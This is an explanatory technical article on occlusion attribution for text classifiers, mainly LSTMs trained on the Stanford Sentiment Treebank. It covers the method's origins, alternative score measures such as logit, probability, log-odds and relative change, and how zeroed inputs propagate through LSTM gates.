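# Occlusion-based attribution for text classifiers: zeroing out words and measuring the change in prediction

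## Text classifiers and the idea of occlusion

Occlusion is a method for explaining a single prediction of a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into fixed classes such as positive and negative film reviews. A researcher replaces part of the text, usually a word, with a stand-in, most simply a vector of zeros, and runs the classifier again. The change in the output is that word's attribution score, which measures how much the word counted for or against the prediction. The researcher repeats this for each word. Researchers adapted the idea from image recognition to text around 2016, and the early studies on text mostly examined long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), then a standard kind of neural network for language.

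Such networks need explaining because their arithmetic doesn't show why a text received its label. A small LSTM for film reviews has about 300,000 adjustable parameters in its recurrent part alone, and the label depends on all of them together. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, give the example of a blogger whose post a system has removed as offensive. A list of the words that triggered the removal would be more useful to the blogger than the decision alone.

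### From a review to a probability

A neural network computes with numbers, so to classify the review "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", the program first replaces each of the seven words with its word embedding, a vector of perhaps 50 or 300 numbers that it looks up in a table. Researchers often start from embeddings already trained on a large body of text, where words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. This is a problem for classifying sentiment because opposites such as "good" and "bad" occur in much the same surroundings, so their vectors are similar too. Further training on labelled reviews can make those vectors more distinct.

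The seven vectors then enter the network one at a time. At each word, a recurrent network combines the new embedding with its hidden state, a vector from the previous step. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *RNNs and LSTMs* that the context has no fixed length limit, because the hidden state can in principle carry information from the first word to the last. Simple recurrent networks are bad at learning to do this because the signal that adjusts them during training shrinks or explodes as it travels back over many words.

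The LSTM eases this problem with a second vector, the memory cell, and three gates that control it. A gate is a set of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network recomputes at every word from that word's embedding and the previous hidden state. As Tai, Socher and Manning (2015) describe in *Improved Semantic Representations From Tree-Structured Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, the forget gate controls how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate how much new information is added, and the output gate how much of the memory passes into the hidden state. In the example, a well-trained network might store something favourable in memory at "smartest" and keep it through "of the summer".

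After the last word, the final hidden state stands for the whole review. A last layer turns it into one raw score per class, the logit, by multiplying the hidden state by a set of weights belonging to that class and adding a constant. A function called the softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. If $f_c$ is the logit of class $c$, its probability is

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(f_c)}{\sum_k \exp(f_k)}$$

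where the sum runs over all the classes. Suppose there are five, from very negative to very positive, and the logits for the review are −2, −1, 0, 1.5 and 2.5. The probabilities are then about 0.7, 2.0, 5.5, 24.7 and 67.1 per cent, and the classifier's label is "very positive". Each logit uses only its own class's weights. Each probability depends on all five logits, because the five probabilities have to add up to one.

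Many of the models in the occlusion literature are bidirectional LSTMs, which run one LSTM over the text from left to right and another from right to left, and join their hidden states. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", the forward LSTM has read only "the" before it reaches "smartest", while the backward LSTM has already read "bonehead comedy of the summer", so the joined state at "smartest" draws on the words on both sides. In experiments by Tai and colleagues, adding the second direction raised accuracy on five-class film review classification from 46.4 to 49.1 per cent.

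### The Stanford Sentiment Treebank

Those reviews, and the one about the bonehead comedy, come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which most experiments with occlusion in LSTMs use. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) introduced it in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. They took 10,662 review snippets from the website Rotten Tomatoes, half positive and half negative, and ran them through a parser, a program that breaks sentences into grammatical phrases. This produced 11,855 sentences containing 215,154 distinct phrases, some of them single words.

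Three people rated each phrase on a 25-position slider that started at neutral. The phrases appeared in random order so that the rest of a sentence would not influence the ratings of its parts. Most annotators chose one of a few marked positions and rarely used the extremes, so Socher and colleagues merged the scale into five labels: very negative, negative, neutral, positive and very positive. The five-label version has 8,544 sentences for training, 1,101 for tuning and 2,210 for testing. A two-label version leaves out the neutral sentences.

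The treebank is unusual in labelling phrases, which matters for scoring single words. Most short phrases are neutral, and strong sentiment tends to build up as phrases get longer. Sentiment can also reverse as a phrase grows. One reviewer complains that a film has no interest in cleverness, wit or any sort of intelligent humour. The list of virtues is positive on its own, but the negation before it makes the whole sentence negative. A word's label in isolation is therefore a poor guide to its effect in a sentence.

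Tai and colleagues trained their LSTMs on the treebank's labelled phrases as well as on full sentences, so the training data included many fragments. But nothing in the treebank resembles a full sentence with a vector of zeros in the middle.

### The question that occlusion answers

Occlusion measures how a trained model's output for a given text changes when part of that text is removed. The model's weights and the rest of the text stay the same. With "smartest" occluded, the probability of "very positive" might fall from 67 per cent to 30, which would be evidence that the prediction relied on that word. Occluding "summer" should leave the probability about the same, but it might not if favourable reviews in the training set happened to mention summer more often than hostile ones did. Detecting such accidental cues is one reason to want attribution scores. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural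 Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) write of unmasking "Clever Hans" predictors, named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture.

This question is easy to confuse with the question of which words a person would underline. Most readers would underline "smartest", and a method that always picked out such words would look convincing whatever the model was doing. Poerner and colleagues object to using human judgements as a yardstick for this reason. In one of their examples, from a collection of internet newsgroup posts, an annotator marked the words that showed a post to be about electronics, but not the surname Kolstad in the sender's address. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that works backwards through the network and leaves the input unchanged, marked the surname as evidence for the electronics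 class. Of the 13 appearances of "Kolstad" in the collection, 11 are in the electronics newsgroup, so a classifier could well learn the name as a sign of the topic. The method was therefore probably right about the classifier, even though its choice counts as a mistake when compared with the annotator's marks.

Those 11 appearances also bear on the separate question of which words in the training data shaped the model. Answering it requires changing the training texts and retraining the model, or estimating the effect of doing so. Occluding "Kolstad" in a single post could show that the prediction depends on the name, but not where that dependence came from. To investigate that, Poerner and colleagues had to count appearances in the corpus, and even then they write only that models "probably" learn the name as an indicator.

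Occlusion measures how a prediction changes when a word is absent, but absence also has no obvious meaning for a recurrent network, which takes in a vector at every position. Either something else must fill the position, or the remaining words must close the gap. The researchers who developed occlusion handled this in several ways, and current methods still differ along the same lines.

### Origins

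In 2008 Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko worked on classifiers for tables of data, where each case has values for a fixed set of attributes. To score an attribute, they compared the model's prediction with the one it would make without knowing that attribute's value. Because most models cannot run with a value missing, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko substituted each value the attribute could take and averaged the predictions, giving common values more weight than rare ones. This avoids having to choose a single replacement value but requires many more runs. It suits a column with a dozen possible values much better than a position in a sentence, where any word in the vocabulary might go.

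The name "occlusion" and the simpler method come from image recognition. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier was locating the object in a photograph or relying on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and with the ball still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in the network's last convolutional layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel. The car example is more instructive for attribution because it shows that part of an input can strongly activate a feature inside the network without being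 the part that most affects the output.

Grey was a convenient choice because Zeiler and Fergus subtracted the average training image from every input, so a patch of roughly average grey would reach the network as numbers near zero. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues instead used a patch of random pixel values, according to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016).

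For text, deletion came first. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, studied a network that takes an image caption and predicts a numerical description of the picture. It used gated recurrent units, a relative of the LSTM. They removed one word at a time, let the caption close up, and measured how far the final hidden state had moved. With $S$ for the full sentence and $S_{\setminus i}$ for the sentence without its $i$-th word, their omission score is

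$$\text{omission}(i, S) = 1 - \text{cosine}\big(h_{\text{end}}(S),\, h_{\text{end}}(S_{\setminus i})\big)$$

where the cosine is 1 if the two hidden states point in the same direction. For a caption about a baby on a bed with a laptop, "baby" and "bed" scored highest. The network's best-matching photograph for the full caption showed a baby on a bed, and without the word "baby" it showed a grown man lying on one.

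Besides using a shortened sentence, the omission score differs from later occlusion scores by comparing two internal states without reference to a class. It therefore cannot be negative or show whether a word counted for or against a label. In a review, "smartest" and "bonehead" could both score high while pushing the prediction in opposite directions.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, instead measured the change at the output, using the log-probability of the correct label. Two of the three had worked the year before on gradient saliency, which estimates a word's importance from how steeply the output responds to a tiny change in its embedding. Li and colleagues criticized that approach for treating the decision score as if it were a linear combination of the input features. Erasing part of the representation and rerunning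 the model doesn't require that assumption. They erased single embedding dimensions, hidden units and whole words in models including LSTMs trained on the treebank.

The paper by Li and colleagues is the usual reference for zeroing in neural text models. They state explicitly that erasing a dimension means setting its value to 0, but for words they mostly write only that the word is erased. Arras and colleagues read this as replacing the word's embedding with zeros and treat it as the textual counterpart of the grey square. Poerner and colleagues also class it as occlusion, in contrast to the deletion used by Kádár and colleagues. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2017) noted the resemblance between the two approaches in the journal version of their article, which has the same title, calling the work of Li and colleagues "similar to ours".

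Transformers have since replaced LSTMs in most text classification. They relate all the words of a text to one another directly, instead of passing a memory along from word to word as LSTMs do. Occlusion carried over easily because it only requires altering the input and reading the output, and papers published in 2026 still use it as a standard method of comparison.

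## How an occlusion score is computed

Occlusion needs a trained classifier, a text and a target class, which is the class whose output the scores will explain. For a sentence of $T$ words the procedure is:

1. Run the classifier on the full sentence and record its output for the target class.
2. Set every number in the first word's embedding to zero, leave the other embeddings in their places, and run the classifier again.
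3. Subtract the new output from the original one. The result is the first word's attribution score.
4. Restore the first word, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other words.

Write $x$ for the sequence of embeddings, $x_{[t=0]}$ for the same sequence with zeros in place of the $t$-th embedding, and $F_c$ for the output that the researcher has chosen to record for class $c$. The score of the $t$-th word is then

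$$R_t = F_c(x) - F_c(x_{[t=0]})$$

A word's score is positive if the output for the target class fell without the word, meaning the word counted for that class, and negative if the output rose, meaning it counted against it. With "very positive" as the target class for "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", "smartest" would probably score positive and "bonehead" negative. Nothing in the procedure is random, so repeating it gives the same scores.

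Scoring a sentence of $T$ words takes $T+1$ runs, one for the original and one for each occluded version. An LSTM takes one step per word, so the runs take $T(T+1)$ steps in all, and the work grows roughly as the square of the sentence's length. The seven-word review needs 56 steps. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) used film reviews of up to 500 words, and a 500-word review needs 250,500 steps. Gradient-based methods need only one forward and one backward pass, or about 1,000 steps for the same review.

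Zeroing a word doesn't change the states a left-to-right LSTM computed for the words before it, so a program can store those states and restart from the occluded position. This saves about half the steps, but the total still grows as $T^2$. The occluded runs are also independent, so a graphics processor can do many at once, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of computation.

### True class or predicted class

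The choice between the true class and the predicted class as the target changes what the scores explain only when the classifier is wrong, because otherwise the two classes are the same. Suppose a two-class model labels the bonehead comedy review negative although the reviewer liked it. If the target is the true class, positive, "bonehead" gets a negative score because it pulled the model away from the right answer. If the target is the predicted class, "bonehead" gets a positive score because it supported the model's answer. Switching the target in a two-class model reverses the sign of every probability difference, because the two probabilities add up to one. With five classes, the scores for one class don't determine the scores for another.

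Using the true class suits error analysis because negative scores then identify the words that misled the model. Li and colleagues use it this way. However, it requires a labelled text, and a blogger whose post a system removed as offensive knows only the system's decision. Arras and colleagues use the true class in their large-scale tests but recommend the predicted class for understanding single classifications. They found explanations of the predicted class more helpful when examining their model's mistakes, although they produced those explanations with layer-wise relevance propagation, not occlusion.

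### Four measures of the change

The researcher must also decide which number to record as the output. The simplest is the logit, which gives the logit difference:

$$R_t^{\text{logit}} = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{[t=0]})$$

Recording the probability instead gives the probability difference, which always lies between −1 and 1:

$$R_t^{\text{prob}} = P_c(x) - P_c(x_{[t=0]})$$

A third option is the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of the target class divided by the probability of everything else:

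$$R_t^{\text{odds}} = L_c(x) - L_c(x_{[t=0]}), \qquad L_c = \log\frac{P_c}{1-P_c}$$

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) uses the log-odds difference for several text classifiers, including LSTMs. It uses base-2 logarithms, so a score of 1 means the word doubled the odds of the target class. The calculations below use natural logarithms.

Li and colleagues use a relative change. Let $S_c = -\log P_c$, which is close to zero when the model is nearly certain of class $c$ and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. With the correct label as the target class, $S_c$ is also the cross-entropy loss, the quantity that training a classifier usually reduces. The formula that fits their published scores is

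$$R_t^{\text{rel}} = \frac{S_c(x_{[t=0]}) - S_c(x)}{S_c(x)}$$

Here the occluded value comes first because $S_c$ rises when the probability falls.

The five-class example from the previous section shows the measures side by side. Suppose that zeroing "smartest" changes the logits as follows:

| Class | Logit, original | Logit, occluded | Logit difference | Probability, original | Probability, occluded | Probability difference |
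|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | −2.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.7% | 2.4% | −1.7 points |
| Negative | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2.0% | 6.6% | −4.6 points |
| Neutral | 0.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 5.5% | 17.8% | −12.3 points |
| Positive | 1.5 | 1.4 | +0.1 | 24.7% | 43.8% | −19.1 points |
| Very positive | 2.5 | 1.0 | +1.5 | 67.1% | 29.4% | +37.7 points |

For the target class "very positive", the same pair of runs gives a logit difference of 1.5, a probability difference of 0.377, a log-odds difference of 1.59 (a fall from 0.71 to −0.88), and a relative score, as defined by Li and colleagues, of about 2.06.

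### Rival classes

In the table, zeroing out "smartest" barely changed the logit of "positive" (a difference of +0.1), but the probability of "positive" rose by 19 points because the logit of "very positive", the strongest competing class, fell by 1.5. Each logit depends only on its own class's weights, so a logit difference doesn't reflect changes in the other classes.

In an extreme case, a word might add exactly 1 to all five logits. Its logit difference would then be 1 for every class, as if it supported all of them, but the softmax would cancel the extra 1, so zeroing the word would leave every probability unchanged. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes how someone could exploit this in an image classifier. Adding the same amount to every logit did not change the predictions, but it made the explanations computed from logits highlight an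 irrelevant corner of the picture. Those explanations were computed from derivatives, but the cancellation works the same way for occlusion.

One remedy is to subtract the average logit difference across the classes from the difference for each class. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which presents the attribution method DeepLIFT, recommends this correction for contributions to logits. In the table the average is 0.02, so the corrected score of "smartest" for "very positive" is 1.48. A word that adds the same amount to every logit gets a corrected score of zero.

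Probability differences need no such correction, because they always add up to zero over the classes. The probabilities add up to one in both runs, so

$$\sum_c R_t^{\text{prob}} = \sum_c P_c(x) - \sum_c P_c(x_{[t=0]}) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

In *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, Harbecke and Alt (2020) propose this property as a requirement for explanation methods and call it Class Zero-Sum. They argue that a method that gives a word positive scores for every class does not help people understand the model.

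Harbecke and Alt also point out that Class Zero-Sum conflicts with Completeness, the requirement that the scores of all the words add up to the prediction. If the scores for each class added up to that class's probability, the total over all classes would be one, but Class Zero-Sum makes it zero. The two requirements are compatible under Ancona and colleagues' definition of Completeness, in which the scores must add up to the prediction minus the prediction for an input with everything removed. For probabilities, these differences add up to zero over the classes.

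The log-odds difference also takes the rivals into account, as becomes clear when one writes the log-odds in terms of logits:

$$L_c = f_c - \log\sum_{k \neq c} \exp(f_k)$$

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses this identity in work on tracing a language model's predictions to its training data. The second term is a combined score for all the rival classes. In the example, removing "smartest" raises this term by 0.09, from 1.79 to 1.88, so the log-odds difference is 1.59 while the logit difference is 1.5.

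With two classes, the log-odds are the gap between the two logits. Researchers who study language models now often call this gap the "logit difference". *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, uses the term for the gap between the logits of a correct token and a competing one in a single run. In occlusion, the logit difference is instead the change in one output between two runs.

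A two-class classifier may have a single output, the logit, which a sigmoid function turns into the probability of one class. This logit is the log-odds of that class, so the logit difference and the log-odds difference are equal.

### The sign of Li and colleagues' equation

Li and colleagues print a different formula from the one given above. In the notation used here, their score for a word in a single text is

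$$\frac{S_c(x) - S_c(x_{[t=0]})}{S_c(x)}$$

with the occluded value second instead of first. They average this ratio over a set of examples, and they use it for embedding dimensions as well as words. As printed, the formula gives negative scores to the words that the model relies on. Suppose that erasing a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 80 to 40 per cent. $S$ then rises from 0.223 to 0.916, and the formula gives −3.1.

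The scores in Li and colleagues' tables have the opposite sign from their formula. According to the captions, negative importance means that the prediction improves when the word is erased, and words such as "masterpiece" have large positive scores. The minus sign in the definition of $S$ may be a mistake, since Li and colleagues describe $S$ in words as the log-likelihood, but removing it would change the sign of both the numerator and the denominator and leave the ratio the same. The order of subtraction has to be reversed.

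The size of the scores supports this reading. $S$ can't be negative, so the printed formula can't give a value above 1, yet the published scores go up to 104. With the two terms swapped, scores have no upper limit and can't fall below −1, the score for a word whose removal makes the model certain of the correct label. The lowest score in the tables is −0.93. One passage in the paper describes the word scores as averaged differences in log-likelihood, without the division. But with natural logarithms, a difference of 104 would require a probability of about $10^{-45}$ after erasure, which is hard to believe as an average.

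Under the corrected formula, "bonehead" scores −0.82 in the bidirectional LSTM for the review of the smartest bonehead comedy, whose correct label is "very positive". This means that zeroing the word reduced $S$ to 18 per cent of its original value. If the model had at first given "very positive" a probability of 20 per cent, zeroing the word would have raised it to about 75 per cent.

Relative scores have no upper limit, so very high ones need more caution. A fall in probability from 99.9 to 90 per cent gives a relative score of about 104, because $S$ was almost zero at the start, while a much larger fall from 60 to 1 per cent gives only about 8.

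### When two measures disagree

For a given text and target class, the probability difference, the log-odds difference and the relative score always rank the words the same way. The original probability is the same for every word, and each of these scores rises as the probability after occlusion falls. The logit difference can rank the words differently because it doesn't depend on the other classes. Someone who just wants to know which word in a review mattered most can use any of the first three scores.

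The choice matters more when a researcher compares texts or models, or averages scores over many sentences. Take two invented two-class models, A and B, which both classify the same review correctly. Zeroing "smartest" lowers the log-odds of the correct class by 2.7 in each, but A was more confident at the start:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, original and occluded | 3.0 and 0.3 | 1.0 and −1.7 |
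| Log-odds difference | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Probability, original and occluded | 95.3% and 57.4% | 73.1% and 15.4% |
| Probability difference | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| $S$, original and occluded | 0.0486 and 0.5544 | 0.3133 and 1.8678 |
| Relative score | 10.4 | 5.0 |

B depended more on "smartest" when measured by probability difference, but A depended on it twice as much as B when measured by Li and colleagues' relative score. Both results follow from A's greater confidence. The curve that turns log-odds into probabilities is nearly flat close to 100 per cent, so the first part of A's fall in log-odds hardly changes its probability. A's confidence also makes its original $S$ very small, and dividing by a small number gives a large score. Without the division, the score would be the increase in $S$, which is 0.51 for A and 1.55 for B, so B's would again be higher.

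An average relative score reflects both how much a model depends on a word and how confident its original prediction was. Li and colleagues use such averages to compare a standard recurrent network with two kinds of LSTM, so some of the differences between their models could come from confidence alone.

Confident classifiers also make probability differences hard to compare. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) examines decision models whose top probability is often above 95 per cent. In its example, a text contains two cues for the same answer, and removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8. The odds fall from about 90 to 1 to about 16 to 1, but the probability falls only from 98.9 to 94.3 per cent. The paper recommends explaining the log-odds instead of the probability. Users can calculate log-odds from the probabilities without access to the model's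 logits.

Log-odds are infinite at a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so probabilities are usually clipped to stay slightly inside those limits. In the paper's tests, clipping at any distance from 0.00001 to 0.001 gave identical word rankings.

The paper's method, KernelSHAP, removes many combinations of words and fits an additive model to the results, so a flattened probability can distort both the size of the words' scores and how they compare with each other. Ordinary occlusion removes only one word at a time, so flattening doesn't change how the words within a text rank by score.

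With gradient methods, measuring a token's influence on a logit can give a very different ranking from measuring its influence on a log-probability or probability. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) uses all three measures to rank prompt tokens by their influence on one generated token. The logit ranking had a correlation of 0.57 with the log-probability ranking and 0.62 with the probability ranking, where 1 means identical rankings. The rankings differ because a log-probability or probability, unlike a raw logit, depends on all the competing outputs. The same distinction applies to occlusion, although these figures don't estimate how much it changes occlusion rankings.

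The probability difference gives the change that a user of the classifier would notice, while the log-odds difference is better for comparing evidence across predictions of different confidence. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) include the choice of output in the first item of their checklist for attribution studies. They also advise checking that two methods explain the same output before treating a disagreement between them as real.

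### The linear case

In one kind of model, occlusion gives a complete account of the logit. Suppose that a classifier adds up the word embeddings, multiplies the sum by a vector of weights $w_c$ for each class, and adds a constant $b_c$, the bias:

$$f_c(x) = b_c + w_c \cdot \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t$$

Zeroing the $t$-th word removes one term from the sum and changes nothing else, so the logit difference is

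$$R_t^{\text{logit}} = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{[t=0]}) = w_c \cdot x_t$$

Gradient times input, a common gradient method, gives the same answer. The gradient of the logit with respect to a word's embedding lists how fast the logit changes with each number in that embedding. Here it is $w_c$ for every word, and multiplying it by the embedding gives $w_c \cdot x_t$ again. Adding up the scores of all the words gives

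$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t^{\text{logit}} = w_c \cdot \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t = f_c(x) - b_c$$

The scores thus account for the entire logit apart from the bias, which doesn't belong to any word.

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, the weights for "positive" are (2, −1), and the embeddings of "smartest" and "bonehead" are (0.9, 0.1) and (−0.3, 0.5). Their scores are 1.7 and −1.1. If the other five words contribute a total of 0.2, the scores add up to 0.8, and a bias of 0.5 brings the logit to 1.3. The gradient is (2, −1) for every word in the review, so a method that used only its size would rate "smartest" and "of" as equally important.

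This result depends on replacing the word with the zero vector. Using another vector $r$ would shift every score by the same amount, giving $w_c \cdot x_t - w_c \cdot r$. The words would keep their order, but some scores could change sign, and the scores would no longer sum to the logit minus the bias.

It also holds only for logits, even in this simple model. The softmax is not linear, so the words' probability differences generally don't add up in the same way. With two classes, log-odds differences do add up, because the log-odds are the difference between two linear logits.

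For models that aren't linear, Ancona and colleagues show how occlusion and gradient times input come apart. For a whole word, their formula becomes

$$R_t^{\text{logit}} = \int_0^1 x_t \cdot \nabla_{x_t} f_c\big(x_{[t=\alpha x_t]}\big)\, d\alpha$$

where $x_{[t=\alpha x_t]}$ is the text with the $t$-th embedding scaled by $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the embedding grows from zeros to its full size, and the integral averages the gradient along the way. Gradient times input uses only the gradient at the end, where the word is fully present. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so the average and the final value agree. In other models they can differ widely, for example when the output has levelled off at the original text but drops steeply as the word shrinks.

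Ancona and colleagues also prove that occlusion scores add up for every group of words only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. Scores add up for a group when their sum equals the change in prediction from zeroing the whole group at once. This is true by definition for a group of one word.

A neural network can come close to this. Ancona and colleagues trained a shallow feed-forward network and an LSTM on IMDb film reviews. For each review, they drew random groups of words and compared each group's summed scores with the actual change in output when the whole group was zeroed out. In the shallow network, the two agreed almost perfectly for nearly all group sizes, so each word in effect contributed a fixed amount regardless of the words around it. Occlusion, gradient times input and the other methods they tested gave equivalent results on this network.

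The LSTM was also 87.3 per cent accurate, but its scores did not add up in this way. Its gates multiply signals from different words, so zeroing one word can also change how much the others contribute.

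## What a zero vector does inside an LSTM

When a researcher replaces a word's embedding with zeros, the LSTM still takes a step at that position, and the step can change its memory. In the notation of Arras and colleagues, who use the most common form of the LSTM, the update at the $t$-th word is

$$\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + U_i x_t + b_i) \\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + U_f x_t + b_f) \\
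o_t &= \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + U_o x_t + b_o) \\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g h_{t-1} + U_g x_t + b_g) \\
c_t &= i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}
\end{aligned}$$

and the new hidden state is $h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$. Here $x_t$ is the word's embedding, $h_t$ the hidden state and $c_t$ the memory cell. The input, forget and output gates are $i_t$, $f_t$ and $o_t$, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The candidate $g_t$ is the new content the network could add to its memory, with values between −1 and 1. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. Training sets the weights $W$ and $U$ and the biases $b$, and the network adds the same biases whatever the input is.

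The current word enters only through the four terms with $U$. Setting $x_t$ to zero removes those terms and leaves the rest:

$$\begin{aligned}
i_t^0 &= \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + b_i), \qquad f_t^0 = \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + b_f), \qquad o_t^0 = \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \\
g_t^0 &= \tanh(W_g h_{t-1} + b_g), \qquad c_t^0 = i_t^0 \odot g_t^0 + f_t^0 \odot c_{t-1}
\end{aligned}$$

When the input is a zero vector, the gates and the candidate depend only on the previous hidden state and the biases. Laurent and von Brecht (2016) use the same equations in *A recurrent neural network without chaos* to study how an LSTM behaves without input. The old memory still passes through a forget gate, so it usually shrinks. The network may also add something new to the memory, because the candidate need not be zero.

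Deleting a word skips its LSTM step, so $h_{t-1}$ and $c_{t-1}$ pass unchanged to the next word. Zeroing and deletion have the same effect at the first word of a text if the candidate biases are zero, because an LSTM normally starts with both states at zero and a zero input then leaves them there. At later words, the two generally differ.

### A single unit of memory

Suppose one unit of memory holds the value 1.0, its forget gate is 0.73 when the input is zero, and the network adds nothing to it. Zeroing the next word shrinks the stored value to 0.73, and zeroing three words in a row shrinks it to $0.73^3$, or about 0.39. Deleting the words instead leaves the value at 1.0.

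The figure of 0.73 comes from a common way of initializing an LSTM. Gu, Gulcehre and colleagues (2019) note in *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks* that programmers often start the forget gate's bias at 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73. A bias of 0 would put the gate near 0.5, and three zeroed words would then leave only 0.125. Training changes the biases, and different units can end up with very different gates.

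Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, turn the bias into a forgetting time. They assume that the input is zero, that the network writes nothing and that the hidden state doesn't affect the forget gate. The memory then shrinks by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, every $T$ steps, where

$$T = \frac{1}{\log(1 + e^{-b_f})}$$

A forget-gate bias of 1 gives a forgetting time of about 3.2 words. Mahto and colleagues found that LSTMs trained to predict English text develop a wide spread of forgetting times. When they set the times by hand, they gave 80 per cent of the units in the middle layer times below 20 words and the rest times ranging up to the thousands. A unit with a time of 20 words keeps 95 per cent of its value through one zeroed word. *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) reports that, in a simplified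 LSTM, the units with the longest memory keep most of their information through 20 consecutive zeros.

An occlusion score compares the zeroed run with the original one, in which the word itself also operated the forget gate. The difference between the two memories just after the word is

$$c_t - c_t^0 = (f_t - f_t^0) \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t - i_t^0 \odot g_t^0$$

Suppose the original word also set the forget gate to 0.73 and added 0.5 to the stored value. The memory is then 1.23 in the original run, 0.73 with the word zeroed and 1.0 with it deleted. Zeroing changes the memory by 0.5, the amount the word added. Deletion changes it by only 0.23, because it removes both that addition and the decay at the same step. In this example, zeroing isolates the word's contribution better than deletion does.

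A word can matter because it causes the LSTM to erase memory. Suppose the memory holds 1, and a word such as "but" sets the forget gate to 0.1 and adds nothing to the memory. The memory would then be 0.1 with the original word and 0.73 with the word zeroed out, so occlusion would still register the word's importance.

### From the changed memory to the output

Zeroing a word changes the hidden state as well as the memory, and the next word's gates depend on that hidden state. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", zeroing "smartest" can therefore change how much the LSTM writes to memory at "bonehead", even though the embedding of "bonehead" is unchanged. The changed state at "bonehead" then affects the gates at "comedy", and so on to the end of the sentence, so the score for "smartest" includes all these later effects.

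*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) describes a network of gated recurrent units that learned an artificial task in which "not" affects the next four words and "extremely" affects only the next one. Zeroing "not" would change how each of the four words after it counts, and occlusion would assign the whole change to "not". Deleting a neutral word just after "not" would bring a fifth word within range of the negation, whereas zeroing the neutral word would keep the distances the same.

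In a bidirectional LSTM the change travels in both directions. The output layer takes the final hidden state of each direction, so the logit of class $c$ is

$$f_c = w_c^{\rightarrow} \cdot h^{\rightarrow} + w_c^{\leftarrow} \cdot h^{\leftarrow} + b_c$$

The arrows mark the forward and backward LSTMs. Each takes a step with a zero input at the occluded position, and the logit difference is the sum of the two resulting changes. "Smartest" is the second of seven words, so five words follow it in the forward direction and one in the backward direction. With a constant forget gate of 0.73, the forward LSTM would keep 21 per cent of what it wrote at "smartest" by its final step, and the backward LSTM would keep 73 per cent. The two changes can have opposite signs and partly cancel.

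### Zero inputs in trained networks

A forget gate of 0.73 would erase almost all memory of the beginning of a long review, but training can make memories last much longer. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs and other recurrent networks on reviews from Yelp, IMDb and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. When they then started the networks from states typical of the test reviews and fed them only zeros, the hidden state almost stopped changing within a few steps.

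The points where the state came to rest lay roughly along a line, and its position on the line reflected how positive or negative the review had been so far. Positive words moved the state one way and negative words the other, while neutral words hardly moved it. In the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, information along the slowest-fading direction lasted about 1,000 steps, while the average review was about 175 words long. Information along the next two directions lasted about 100 steps, and the rest faded faster. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) reports that for classifiers with $N$ classes, the resting points form a shape with $N-1$ dimensions instead of a line.

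In such a network a zeroed word should act much like a neutral one. The stored sentiment stays nearly where it was, and only the less durable information decays. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also found that the average of all the word embeddings was almost exactly the zero vector. Near a resting point, they approximate the network with a linear system in which the $t$-th word adds its own term to the final state of a text of $T$ words:

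$$(J^{\text{rec}})^{T-t} \, J^{\text{inp}} x_t$$

The matrix $J^{\text{inp}}$ describes the word's immediate effect, and $J^{\text{rec}}$ carries that effect forward one step. Zeroing $x_t$ removes the word's term and leaves the other words' terms unchanged, as in the linear classifier of the previous section.

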